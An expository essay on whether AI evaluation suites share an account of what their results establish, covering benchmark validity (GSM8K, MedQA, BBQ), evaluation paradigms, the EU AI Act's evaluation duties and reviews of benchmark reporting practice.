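# Whether AI evaluation suites share an account of what they establish

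## Benchmarks, suites and the question of a shared account

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to learn what they can do, how dependably they do it and what harm they might cause. Companies test their own models before release, and academics, government institutes and outside firms test them too. Most published results are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the answers. A company announcing a new model usually publishes many benchmark scores side by side, covering areas such as mathematics, programming, medical knowledge, social bias and refusal of dangerous requests.

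People tend to read such a table as one picture of the system. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how scores serve as summaries of capability and safety that guide decisions about adoption and research priorities. Reading the table as one picture is safe only if the people who made the tests share an account of what each result establishes. It is not obvious that they do, since many of the tests come from separate groups with different aims.

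### One benchmark taken apart

GSM8K is a useful example because it is simple. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built it at OpenAI and described it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains about 8,500 school-level arithmetic problems, written by people, that each take two to eight steps to solve. About 1,000 are for testing and the rest are for training. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model has to give the total, which is 72.

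*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models, which are systems that generate text. It uses GSM8K to show the parts of a benchmark. The construct is the quality under study, in this case multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe that directly, so the benchmark substitutes a task, writing short answers to school word problems. The metric is exact match, meaning that an answer earns the point only if it equals the reference answer. The claim is whatever someone then concludes about the model.

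The claims made for a benchmark can be much broader than its tasks. In OpenAI's announcement of GSM8K, Cobbe and Kosaraju describe producing correct arguments and recognising incorrect ones as key challenges in developing more general AI, and school mathematics as an ideal testbed for both. That claim depends on whether solving word problems, such as working out how many clips Natalia sold, is evidence of those broader abilities.

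Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number by faulty reasoning, which exact match cannot detect. Reference answers can also be wrong. In one of the paper's three sample problems, Tina provides 36 sodas for a party. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution mistakenly adds another 3 to the total drunk and gets 11, so a model that answered 14 would be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2 percent of problems have serious errors, so such errors matter mostly for models near the top of the scale.

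How much does a score support by itself? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a fairly strict answer. The share of test problems a model gets wrong is an estimate of the share it would get wrong on an endless supply of problems from the same source. Three conditions are enough to justify the estimate:

- the test problems are independent of the model, so nobody has trained it on them;
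- they are independent draws from one and the same distribution;
- there are enough of them.

On a test of 1,000 problems, a model that would solve half of all such problems will score between about 47 and 53 percent, 95 times in 100. Any stronger claim needs extra assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement and the assumptions together imply the inference. Inferring from a GSM8K score that "this model can reason mathematically" would need, among other things, two assumptions that do not follow from the score, namely that right answers mostly come from sound steps and that school word problems are a fair sample of mathematical reasoning.

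### Items, harnesses, suites and programmes

The question about Natalia's clips is one item in a benchmark. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including the prompts, any tools the model may use and the way it manages memory. It can change the result a good deal. Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to mark sums for a calculator, which then filled in the results, while *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) had models do the arithmetic themselves. Both used the same problems, but the calculator largely removed arithmetic from what was tested.

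Cobbe and colleagues also had a model write 100 candidate solutions to each problem and a second model, the verifier, choose among them. This improved the score about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. When they trained a six-billion-parameter model to give the final number without written steps, its score dropped from 20.6 to 5.2 percent. These figures are for 2021 models and do not show what current ones can do. A GSM8K score therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model, and two published scores may differ because their set-ups did.

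An evaluation suite is several benchmarks or tests reported together, as on a website that lists their scores. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) is a well-known suite that includes GSM8K as one scenario. Desai and colleagues count 142 models and 51 benchmarks in its data. An evaluation programme is an organisation's continuing plan of tests, together with the decisions they are meant to inform. For example, a developer has a programme if it tests every new model for skill at computer intrusion and uses the results to set the terms of release.

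### From one narrow task to many

Benchmarking began as an answer to a funding problem. Early AI researchers promised far more than they delivered. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Governments responded to the poor results by cutting their support, and officials at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress.

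*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces what researchers now call the common task framework to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA in the 1980s. Under this framework, everyone works on the same narrow problem with the same public training data, and a common metric ranks their systems on test data they have not seen. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes an early case, a speech-recognition programme that DARPA funded in 1986. Wayne had a US government standards institute assemble shared recordings, and he graded success by performance on them. The computer scientist Kenneth Church later called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". The first version of one such collection, TIMIT, came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. In its full form, it contains recordings of 630 speakers reading ten sentences each, with separate portions for training and testing.

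Under this arrangement nobody needed much of a theory about what the score meant. The funder wanted machines that made fewer mistakes in recognising speech, and the score counted those mistakes, so the construct and the task were nearly the same. Rankings also held up surprisingly well across datasets. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, models that did better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, generally did better on other image datasets too, although their accuracy figures did not carry over.

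General-purpose language models upset this in two ways. They train on huge collections of internet text, so an evaluator often cannot tell whether a model has already seen the test questions or something close to them. And one model can attempt almost any task someone can describe, so evaluators score it on dozens of tasks and combine the results into a ranking. Combining rankings is an old problem in voting theory with no perfect solution. The article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order of the top models.

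When models are ordered by average rank, adding new models can reverse the order of two that were already there. In a hypothetical case, model A beats model B on two of three tests and loses to it on the third, so A has the better average rank. Two weaker models, C and D, are then added. Both finish behind B on every test but ahead of A on the third. A now places first, first and fourth, for an average of 2, and B places second, second and first, for an average of about 1.7. B has moved ahead of A even though both models' answers are the same as before.

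The choice of tests has a similar effect. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) discusses the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, which holds that small changes in the selection of tasks can substantially reorder the methods being compared. Nguyen sees a deeper difficulty in the lack of a reasonably clear idea of what intelligence is, without which evaluations risk fragmenting across tasks and research programmes, and progress stops being cumulative. Scores for "reasoning" or "harmlessness" stand for something that people have to define and then argue for, unlike in the speech programme, where everybody could say what the number was for.

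### Kinds of validity evidence

Psychologists have long had this problem, since nobody can measure depression or intelligence directly. They use the term construct validity for how far a score supports claims about the construct the test is named after. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, apply the idea to MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Their comparison of MedQA with patient records from a large academic hospital illustrates two kinds of evidence.

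Content validity is the extent to which a test's items represent the whole construct rather than a convenient part of it. Alaa and colleagues sorted MedQA questions and real clinical notes into 15 kinds of clinical situation and counted the medical concepts in each text. MedQA emphasised diagnosis at the expense of treatment, and its case descriptions contained far fewer concepts than real notes, where a doctor has to pick out the relevant details from many others.

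Predictive validity is the extent to which a good score predicts good performance on the task people care about. For each MedQA question, Alaa and colleagues found ten real cases that depended on the same drug or diagnosis. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 71 percent of the exam questions right but only 28 percent of the real cases. Meta's Llama 3 got 54 and 48 percent, so it did worse than GPT-4 on the exam but better on the real cases. When GPT-4 had answered an exam question correctly, its accuracy on the matching real cases was 29 percent, barely above its overall 28 percent. GPT-4 often gave no answer at all on the real notes, and Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared drug or diagnosis may be a poor measure of clinical similarity. Still, the experiment shows that anyone with suitable records can check whether a benchmark score predicts performance on real cases.

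The remaining two kinds of evidence rest on correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of results move together. Suppose four models finish in the order A, B, C, D on one test and B, A, C, D on another. The rank correlation is 0.8. Identical orders would give 1, exactly reversed orders would give −1, and a value near 0 means that knowing one ranking doesn't help predict the other. A correlation doesn't show why two tests agree. They may measure the same thing, or bigger models may happen to do better on both.

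Convergent validity means that tests of the same construct agree. Alaa and colleagues point to a public leaderboard for medical language models on which the order of the models changes from benchmark to benchmark, even where the benchmarks supposedly evaluate the same task. Discriminant validity means that results from tests of different constructs do not correlate strongly. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, does not clearly separate bias from poor reasoning. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong; the correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues compared rankings across dozens of models and found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

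Such evidence is harder to interpret for AI than for psychology. Psychologists can compare a new depression questionnaire with an older one they already trust. Desai and colleagues note that few if any AI benchmarks have been validated in this way, and that a weak correlation between two reasoning tests could mean that one of them is bad or that their makers meant different, equally defensible things by "reasoning".

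Researchers also try to explain the correlations with a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred from a pattern of scores. In the simplest version, each model has an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half; when ability is one unit higher, it is about 73 percent. Desai and colleagues use this to test whether two benchmarks require two abilities. They hide a fifth of the answers, then compare how well they can predict them using one θ per model and using two, one for each benchmark. If the single θ predicts them just as well, the answers give little reason to believe in two abilities. The procedure doesn't identify the shared ability, which could be reasoning or skill at following instructions about format.

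### Five questions

The question of whether evaluators share an account of what their tests establish combines several questions, and answering yes to one tells us little about the others.

1. Do evaluators have a common purpose? A researcher comparing two training methods and an official deciding whether to permit a product may run the same benchmark and need different things from it.
2. Do they define their constructs, so that a reader can tell what "reasoning" or "safety" covers and what it leaves out?
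3. Do they agree on a standard of validity? One team may be satisfied when experts approve the questions, while another wants proof that scores predict performance at work.
4. Do the scores cohere, with tests of one construct agreeing and tests of different constructs coming apart?
5. Can separate results be joined into one argument about one system?

A hypothetical city is choosing a chatbot to answer questions about housing benefit, and it asks three teams to test candidates for honesty. The first team checks facts, the second checks whether a chatbot drops a correct answer when a user pushes back, and the third counts how often it admits that it does not know. The teams share a purpose, since they all understand the decision and want to inform it. Their scores also agree, with rankings across 20 candidates correlating at above 0.9. But nobody has defined honesty, and the agreement may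 only reflect that the larger models did better at everything. The teams also tested different systems, because the first gave the chatbots web search, the second did not, and the third used last year's versions. The city therefore cannot combine the three results into a statement about any chatbot it could buy.

Now suppose the city starts again with two tests, one of the chatbot's accuracy about the benefit rules and one of whether it keeps other claimants' records private. Rankings on the two tests are uncorrelated, but both teams test the version the city would deploy, with the same tools and prompts, and the city has decided beforehand that it needs a pass on each. The city can therefore combine the two results, and the lack of correlation is not a problem.

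## What different evaluators are trying to find out

The city could combine its two results because it had decided beforehand what it needed to know. AI evaluators as a group have made no such decision and often want to know different things. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) sort their motives into three kinds. Some evaluators want to compare systems, to choose one or track progress between generations. Others want to understand what causes a system's behaviour. Others want assurance, meaning knowledge of the conditions under which a system works reliably, or of a limit on how badly it can behave.

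These purposes call for different tests. Suppose the city puts the same 1,000 questions about housing benefit to two chatbots. The first gets 980 right, with its 20 mistakes scattered across topics. The second gets 990 right, but it misses all ten questions about eviction. If the city wants the chatbot that is right more often, it can compare the averages and choose the second. If it wants assurance that tenants facing eviction can rely on the answers, the second fails, which its average doesn't show. Ten questions are also too few to show that the first is reliable on eviction. A researcher who wants to understand the failure would need a third kind of test. She might write pairs of eviction questions that differ in a single detail, such as whether the tenant gives a date, and see which change makes the answers go wrong.

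Averages also understate the risk from persistent users. If each attempt to get another tenant's address from a chatbot has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chatbot protects the address 99.9 percent of the time on average, but someone who tries 1,000 times has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once.

The choice of tasks also depends on the evaluator's aim. A fair comparison needs the same tasks for every system, or at least tasks from the same source, so that differences in the results come from the systems. An evaluator seeking assurance has good reason to vary the tasks. In red-teaming, people or automated agents try to provoke a system into bad behaviour, and they can follow up wherever it looks weak, so each system faces different attacks. If the testers find twelve flaws in one chatbot and five in another, the city can't conclude that the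 second is safer, because the testers may have had better ideas when attacking the first.

One test can serve several purposes, but *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a proposed format for documenting evaluations, warns that these purposes often have conflicting design priorities. For example, developers rerun old tests after an update to check that nothing has broken, which *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) compares to unit testing in software engineering. Questions that every good model already answers correctly are ideal for this because any new mistake stands out, but they are nearly useless for ranking good models.

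### Six paradigms

Burden and colleagues annotated more than 125 evaluation papers on dimensions that included what quality the paper tested, how it summarised the results, where its tasks came from, whether the tasks stayed fixed, who did the testing and why. A paper could have several values on one dimension. They then measured the distance between each pair of papers as the share of their combined values that the two did not have in common. For example, if one paper has the values "performance, average, fixed tasks, comparison" and another has "safety, average, fixed tasks, assurance", they share two of six distinct values, so the distance is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67. On a map drawn from these distances, the papers form clusters that correspond to what Burden and colleagues call paradigms, groups of studies with similar methods, goals and assumptions.

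| Paradigm | Papers | Share | Main motive | Usual summary of results | A typical study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 | 57% | Comparison | Averages | Labelling the photographs in ImageNet |
| Evals | 13 | 10% | Assurance, understanding | Worst cases, sometimes averages | Red-teaming a language model |
| Construct-oriented | 15 | 12% | Understanding | Performance as a function of task features | Estimating ability at eighth-grade mathematics with psychometric methods |
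| Exploratory | 18 | 14% | Understanding | Averages and close reading of answers | Checking whether a model trained on "A is B" also learns "B is A" |
| Real-world impact | 4 | 3.2% | Comparison | Averages | Asking people how helpful they find a model for mathematics |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | 10 | 7.9% | Assurance | Worst cases | Establishing safety bounds for autonomous driving |

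The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because a few papers belong to two paradigms. In one of these papers, language models wrote a large set of test questions. The result was a standard benchmark, but it was meant for safety assurance, as evals typically are.

"Evals" here means only safety evaluations, such as tests for dangerous capabilities. TEVV is also concerned with safety but comes from formal software verification, and it tries to define the quality being tested precisely and prove or measure a bound on it. Construct-oriented studies usually start from an existing theory of some mental trait and estimate that trait as a latent variable. Exploratory studies start from a hunch, often prompted by odd behaviour, and use tasks designed to rule out other explanations. Studies of real-world impact often run trials in which some people work with an AI system and others work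 without one. In one study, human reviewers found research ideas from language models more novel than those from people, but less feasible.

The percentages describe a sample that Burden and colleagues selected, which they say is not exhaustive. They concentrated on the previous five years, added older works still in wide use, and left out purely theoretical papers and studies of models' inner workings. They think benchmarking may be over-represented because of current trends in the field, but they also deliberately looked for papers that differed from one another, which probably raised the share of the rare kinds. So 57 percent is a poor estimate of benchmarking's share of the whole field, and four papers are too few for the real-world figure to mean much. The annotation also required judgement; for instance, Burden and colleagues mention that it can be hard to distinguish an average broken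 down by category from a rough model of how performance depends on the task.

The survey is better evidence that these kinds of work exist and that motive and method tend to go together. But motive was one of the dimensions used to make the map, so some of the clustering results from that choice.

### One term, two meanings

Burden and colleagues point out that the term "capability evaluations" covers both the tests developers and regulators use to decide whether a system is safe to deploy and the tests organisations thinking of adopting a system use to find out whether it can automate their tasks. If a model wrote a working attack on a company's network in five attempts out of 100, a firm that wanted to automate its security testing would probably find it too unreliable to buy. A regulator might find the same result alarming, because an attacker needs only one success.

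Context can change how much a capability matters even when the purpose stays the same. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of classification skill, which matters much more in healthcare or criminal justice than in recommending entertainment.

The European Union's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring how capable a general-purpose model is and for looking for ways it could do harm. Under Article 51, a model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to establish with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". The Act also presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so the label can apply before anyone has tested the model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Article 55 then requires the model's provider to perform "model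 evaluation" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that this evaluation should include adversarial testing and should take place in particular before the model first goes on the market.

Two studies for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, show how different the resulting tests can be, though neither states the Commission's position. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so measuring them requires comparing models. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose combining scores on fixed benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming into one weighted total and comparing it with a reference model's total. They use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration,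 leave the choice of reference model to the authorities and recommend revising the benchmarks and threshold every six months. Companies selling models usually want high scores, but a high score here brings extra legal duties, so Hobbhahn and colleagues also suggest ways to stop companies from doing badly on purpose.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, explains why the total would not be enough for assurance. A model can score below the leaders on general benchmarks and still be willing and able to help with a cyberattack. He therefore recommends tests aimed at particular harms, with the more expensive ones reserved for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses. He also wants red-teaming, because fixed tests of any kind can miss unforeseen interactions and experts may find ways around them. Under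 this plan, comparing a model's capability with a reference model's would help decide whether evaluators must seek assurance about it. Falling below the threshold shows only that a model is less capable than the reference model, so the plan works only if nobody treats that result as assurance.

### What ethics and safety researchers ask of evidence

Evaluators also belong to different research communities. AI ethics has mostly studied injustice and other harms from systems already in use, while AI safety has concentrated on anticipating risks from systems' growing capabilities. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 prominent laboratories and individual researchers.

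A language model scored ethics and safety papers from 1 to 4 on how directly they engaged with the other field's positions and how far they combined the two fields' concerns. About 95 percent scored low on both. A second language model read the remaining 163 papers in full and sorted them by theme. The most common theme, "Safety claims must earn evidential authority", appeared in 74.65 percent of the ethics papers and 76.09 percent of the safety papers.

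The three-quarters figure applies only to the small minority of ethics and safety papers that engage with the other field or combine the two fields' concerns. Working back from the published percentages, that is roughly 53 of 71 such ethics papers and 70 of 92 such safety papers. People who write these papers are probably more inclined than most to argue about evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they did not compare the sorting by theme with an independent human judgement, though they did check the earlier scores on 272 papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was initially only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures do not come from a fully independent check.

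Even so, both groups worry that an instrument may measure something other than what its name suggests. One of the ethics papers objects that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they claim to measure. One of the safety papers examines probes, which are tools for reading a model's internal states, and finds that a probe meant to detect truthfulness might instead be detecting whether a sentence contains a negation.

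Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that a joint account of what evaluations can and cannot establish is the largest opportunity for AI ethics and AI safety to work together. That seems reasonable, but it means no such account exists yet. Two groups can agree that safety claims need good evidence and still disagree about what counts as good. On benchmarks, ethics papers focus on fairness and equitable outcomes, while safety papers focus on robustness, misuse and capabilities that nobody can control, so a test that satisfied one group could easily leave the other unconvinced.

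### Fragmentation or division of labour

Burden and colleagues think this variety has drawbacks. They say the paradigms often develop in isolation, with conflicting terms and little attention to each other's results, and that this contributes to deployed systems falling short of expectations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a similar waste, in which one field "rediscovers" another's concepts without citing it, while problems that belong to both fields are neglected.

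*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that leaderboards, benchmarks and audits together still can't give assurance about how a system will perform in different domains or for different groups of users. This matters because static benchmarks, which helped researchers pursue shared directions, now appear in companies' release criteria and marketing, in procurement guidelines and in policy debates. The paper calls for a science of evaluation, with testable theories and instruments that give consistent results and improve over time.

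They take safety engineering as their model. The car industry first blamed accidents on drivers and responded with driver education and licences. As deaths kept rising, attention moved to the "crashworthiness" of the car, and Europe later widened this to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. The quality under test changed repeatedly, but there were institutions that could set standards, monitor results and enforce changes. Such institutions need money. Running the HELM suite once on its 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones. Scattered research groups can't easily repeat work on that scale.

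The other reading is that people with different questions should use different tests. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* traces much of the confusion about benchmarks to people treating distinct objectives as interchangeable, which a single shared method would not fix. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar case about outside audits of AI companies. Some audits help a private party make a decision. Others have to make a company's promises credible to people who do not trust it, and these need to be more demanding. A single standard would be too weak for the second kind or needlessly demanding for the first.

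Researchers who use different tests may still agree about what they are studying. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that someone can believe intelligence is one universal process and still use separate tests for each domain, because a universal measure isn't currently feasible.

Both sides accept several kinds of test, but they differ over whether the separate efforts amount to a working system. Weidinger and colleagues say that evaluation cannot be "one size fits all". To study misinformation, they would check a model's statements for accuracy, run experiments on whether people believe them, and examine how they spread through wider systems. Burden and colleagues likewise give each paradigm its own role. The maker of a self-driving car needs strong guarantees, while someone deploying a program that recognises pets can probably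 rely on its average score on representative pictures.

The lack of engagement between ethics and safety papers does not settle this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a low score shows only that a paper did not discuss the other field in depth. A paper on how a network stores facts has little reason to discuss discrimination in hiring, and a field with a healthy division of labour would contain many such papers.

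In a working division of labour, people would use each result for the purpose it was made for, and somebody would combine the results when a decision needed more than one kind. The evidence that either happens is mixed at best. The use of static benchmarks in procurement and release decisions suggests that people often treat results made for comparison as assurance. Burden and colleagues found that developers of leading general-purpose models commonly use capability benchmarks alongside safety evals, but that other combinations are fairly rare.

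Gaps in coverage also matter, because a proper division of labour would leave someone responsible for each important question. Weidinger and colleagues cite a finding that, by December 2023, less than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system. That figure is old and may well have improved, but it is consistent with the 2025 survey's count of four real-world studies.

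Differences in purpose can't explain all the variety among evaluations. The survey lists three motives and six paradigms, and each motive is prominent in at least two of the paradigms. Evals and TEVV, for example, are both meant to provide assurance, and both involve looking for worst cases. Yet evals often rely on testers' subjective judgement of what a chatbot says, while TEVV practitioners prefer formal definitions and objective standards. Burden and colleagues give a plausible explanation: formal guarantees require a deep understanding of the system, and nobody has that for the largest language models. If so, the difference comes from the type of system being evaluated.

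The best test would therefore compare studies that share a purpose and examine the same type of system. Burden and colleagues have published their annotated list of papers, so someone could pick out studies from different disciplines that seek assurance about language models, then check whether they define their terms alike and cite each other. If so, the variety elsewhere looks more like specialisation. But if the studies keep inventing the same methods under different names, Burden and colleagues are right to call it fragmentation.

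## How benchmark authors define and defend what they measure

Two evaluators can share a purpose and still mean different things by "reasoning" or "safety". Benchmark authors can reduce the confusion by defining the construct and giving reasons to think their tasks measure it. Some critics doubt this can work for very broad constructs.

### Can a finite set of tasks stand for a general ability?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues make the case against broad benchmarks in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The rooms follow no system (one is "The Carrot Room", another "The Tall Hall"), and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think benchmarks of general "visual understanding" or "language understanding"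 are a lot like this museum. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A general ability applies to an open-ended range of situations. Understanding English, for instance, takes knowledge of the world as well as of the language, and there is no end to what a reader might need to know.
2. A benchmark is a finite set of data that particular people collected at a particular time and place.
3. If the tasks were a real test of a general ability, the makers would have chosen them systematically, or from a theory of that ability.
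4. In practice, makers mostly use whatever tasks are easily available.

They conclude that such a benchmark can't measure general ability, and that adding more tasks wouldn't fix that.

The evidence about how makers choose tasks comes from two famous benchmarks, GLUE and ImageNet. GLUE, a collection of English language tasks, began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues. Its makers dropped tasks that had licensing problems or awkward formats, or that models already did too well on, which left eight or nine. All of these involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences. ImageNet's categories came from an existing English word database. In the 2011 version, 45 percent of the images came from the United States, 1 percent from China and 1.2 percent from India. Despite such limits, Microsoft claimed in 2021 that beating the human score on GLUE's successor was "an important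 milestone toward general AI".

Polls show that a finite sample can be enough, which is one reply to the objection that benchmarks are finite. A poll of 1,000 voters can predict an election because pollsters know who the voters are and can draw a sample from them. But nobody has a list of all the situations in which someone might need to understand English, so the comparison with polling doesn't justify benchmarks whose makers picked the tasks for convenience.

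A more modest reply is that a broad sample can be useful without being representative. A model that does well on all of GLUE's tasks has at least shown that it isn't a specialist in one of them. Raji and colleagues accept this, and say explicitly that they don't deny such benchmarks are useful. A broad score might also predict performance on other tasks, which researchers can test directly. If it does, the score is evidence of something wider than the benchmark, whatever the reasons for choosing its tasks. The argument is therefore much weaker against authors who have checked this than against those who infer general ability from the variety of their tasks alone.

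### A review of 445 benchmarks

GLUE and ImageNet might be unusual. Bean and colleagues looked at a much larger group, starting with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning (2018 to 2024) and language processing (2020 to 2024). They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" and found 2,189 papers. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove papers that did not introduce a benchmark, had another main purpose or needed material such as audio, which left 522. A team of 29 specialists reviewed these by hand and kept 445.

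The reviewers used a codebook, a fixed set of questions about whether each paper's authors defined their construct, where the tasks came from, how the answers were scored, and what evidence the authors gave that the benchmark was valid. One specialist answered the questions for each paper. A second sorted the answers into standard categories, and the first checked the sorting. For a random sample of 46 papers, two people reviewed each paper separately so that Bean and colleagues could see how often they agreed.

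| Finding | Share of benchmarks | How often two reviewers agreed | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors define the construct | 78.2% | 54% | 0.07 |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those defined | 49% | 0.32 |
| Authors offer evidence of validity | 53.4% | 54% | 0.31 |
| Authors compare results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 61% | 0.22 |
| Authors give a human baseline | 32.4% | 80% | 0.61 |
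| Authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not given | Not given |
| Claims stay within the authors' own definition | About 96% | 93% | 0.85 |

A definition is contested if people use the same term in several ways, or if nobody has a clear account of it. "Harmlessness" is one example. Defining a contested term still helps readers see which meaning a test is about. But two teams could each define harmlessness precisely and test different things, so even if everyone in the field defined their terms, they might not share an account of what their tests establish.

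The data support saying that about half of the constructs are contested, but not a figure as precise as 47.8 percent. The appendix counts 225 benchmarks with contested constructs and 203 with widely agreed ones, which would make about 53 percent contested. These counts total 428, more than the 348 benchmarks that came with a definition, so the reviewers seem to have judged the construct even when the paper left it undefined.

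The evidence of validity is often thin too. Authors could count as offering some if they used real programming tasks or suggested that their design better captured what users want. Only 23 papers, about one in twenty, compared their results with a more realistic setting. The main text puts the share at 31.2 percent, but the appendix shows that this figure also includes 119 benchmarks that reviewers considered realistic in themselves.

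The lack of statistics matters when scores are close. If two models score 80 and 82 percent on a test of 500 questions and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so the 2-point gap could easily be luck. When a paper reports only the two scores, readers may conclude that the second model is better.

Some of the results are more favorable to benchmark authors than Raji and colleagues' assessment. Over half of the benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, in which the makers map out a space of tasks and deliberately choose from it. At least 27 percent used convenience sampling, so GLUE is neither an outlier nor clearly typical. Reviewers agreed poorly on how makers had sampled, with a kappa of 0.12. Authors also rarely made claims that went beyond their own definitions, perhaps partly because a vague or very broad definition is easy to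 stay within. Much of the exaggeration may also come later, from companies and other users of the benchmark, as in the Microsoft example.

### What better practice would look like

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark authors define the construct they want to measure, measure only that, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination (models having seen the test material in training), use statistics, analyse errors and justify the benchmark's validity. They illustrate these eight recommendations with GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

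GSM8K defines what it measures fairly well. The paper describes its content as school maths with basic arithmetic, and attributes the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues would also label how much each problem demands of each skill. A model that misreads "half as many clips in May" has a different weakness from one that understands the sentence but can't plan the steps.

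Bean and colleagues suggest moving the arithmetic into the scoring so that scores don't depend on whether a model has a calculator. A model could answer "48 + 48/2", and the scoring program would calculate 72.

Bean and colleagues would also add reworded versions of the questions, because small changes in wording can cause language models to make mistakes. The GSM8K data were new, which avoids the problems of reused data, but contamination has probably inflated scores since then. Models did noticeably worse on a new set of similar questions written by other researchers. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. They praise the original paper for reporting variation over several runs but criticize it for not analyzing errors.

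They consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of school maths. They are more doubtful about interpreting its scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general, and wish its authors had discussed how the two are related.

### How reliable is the review?

Bean and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.524, which they describe as moderate. Their version of kappa adjusts the share of papers on which two reviewers agree, P, for the number of possible answers, k:

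kappa = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Reviewers picking answers at random would get a kappa of 0. Agreement varied widely around the average. Reviewers nearly always agreed on easy questions, such as whether a benchmark is publicly available, but the headline findings depend on harder ones.

Reviewers answered yes or no to whether each paper defined its construct, and they agreed on 54 percent of papers, which gives a kappa of 0.07. Their agreement may even have been worse than chance, since two people who each said "yes" to a random 78 percent of papers would agree about 66 percent of the time. The sample is small, so the shortfall could be bad luck, but there is little sign that reviewers were applying the same standard to the codebook question, which was itself a measurement with an unclear construct.

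The overall share could still be about right if the reviewers' mistakes cancelled out, but they may not have. It's reasonable to believe that many authors leave their constructs undefined or disputed, but not to treat 78.2 percent as a precise figure. The finding on human baselines is more reliable.

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) provide a partial check in *BetterBench*, which used a different method. They scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, each worth 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. At least two people scored each benchmark and had to reach a consensus. Seventeen benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing the published results. Fourteen neither repeated their tests on the same model nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. The other ten, or 42 percent, addressed uncertainty in some way, compared with 16 percent in the larger review, a minority in both samples. The gap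 isn't surprising, since Reuel and colleagues favoured well-known benchmarks and asked a slightly different question.

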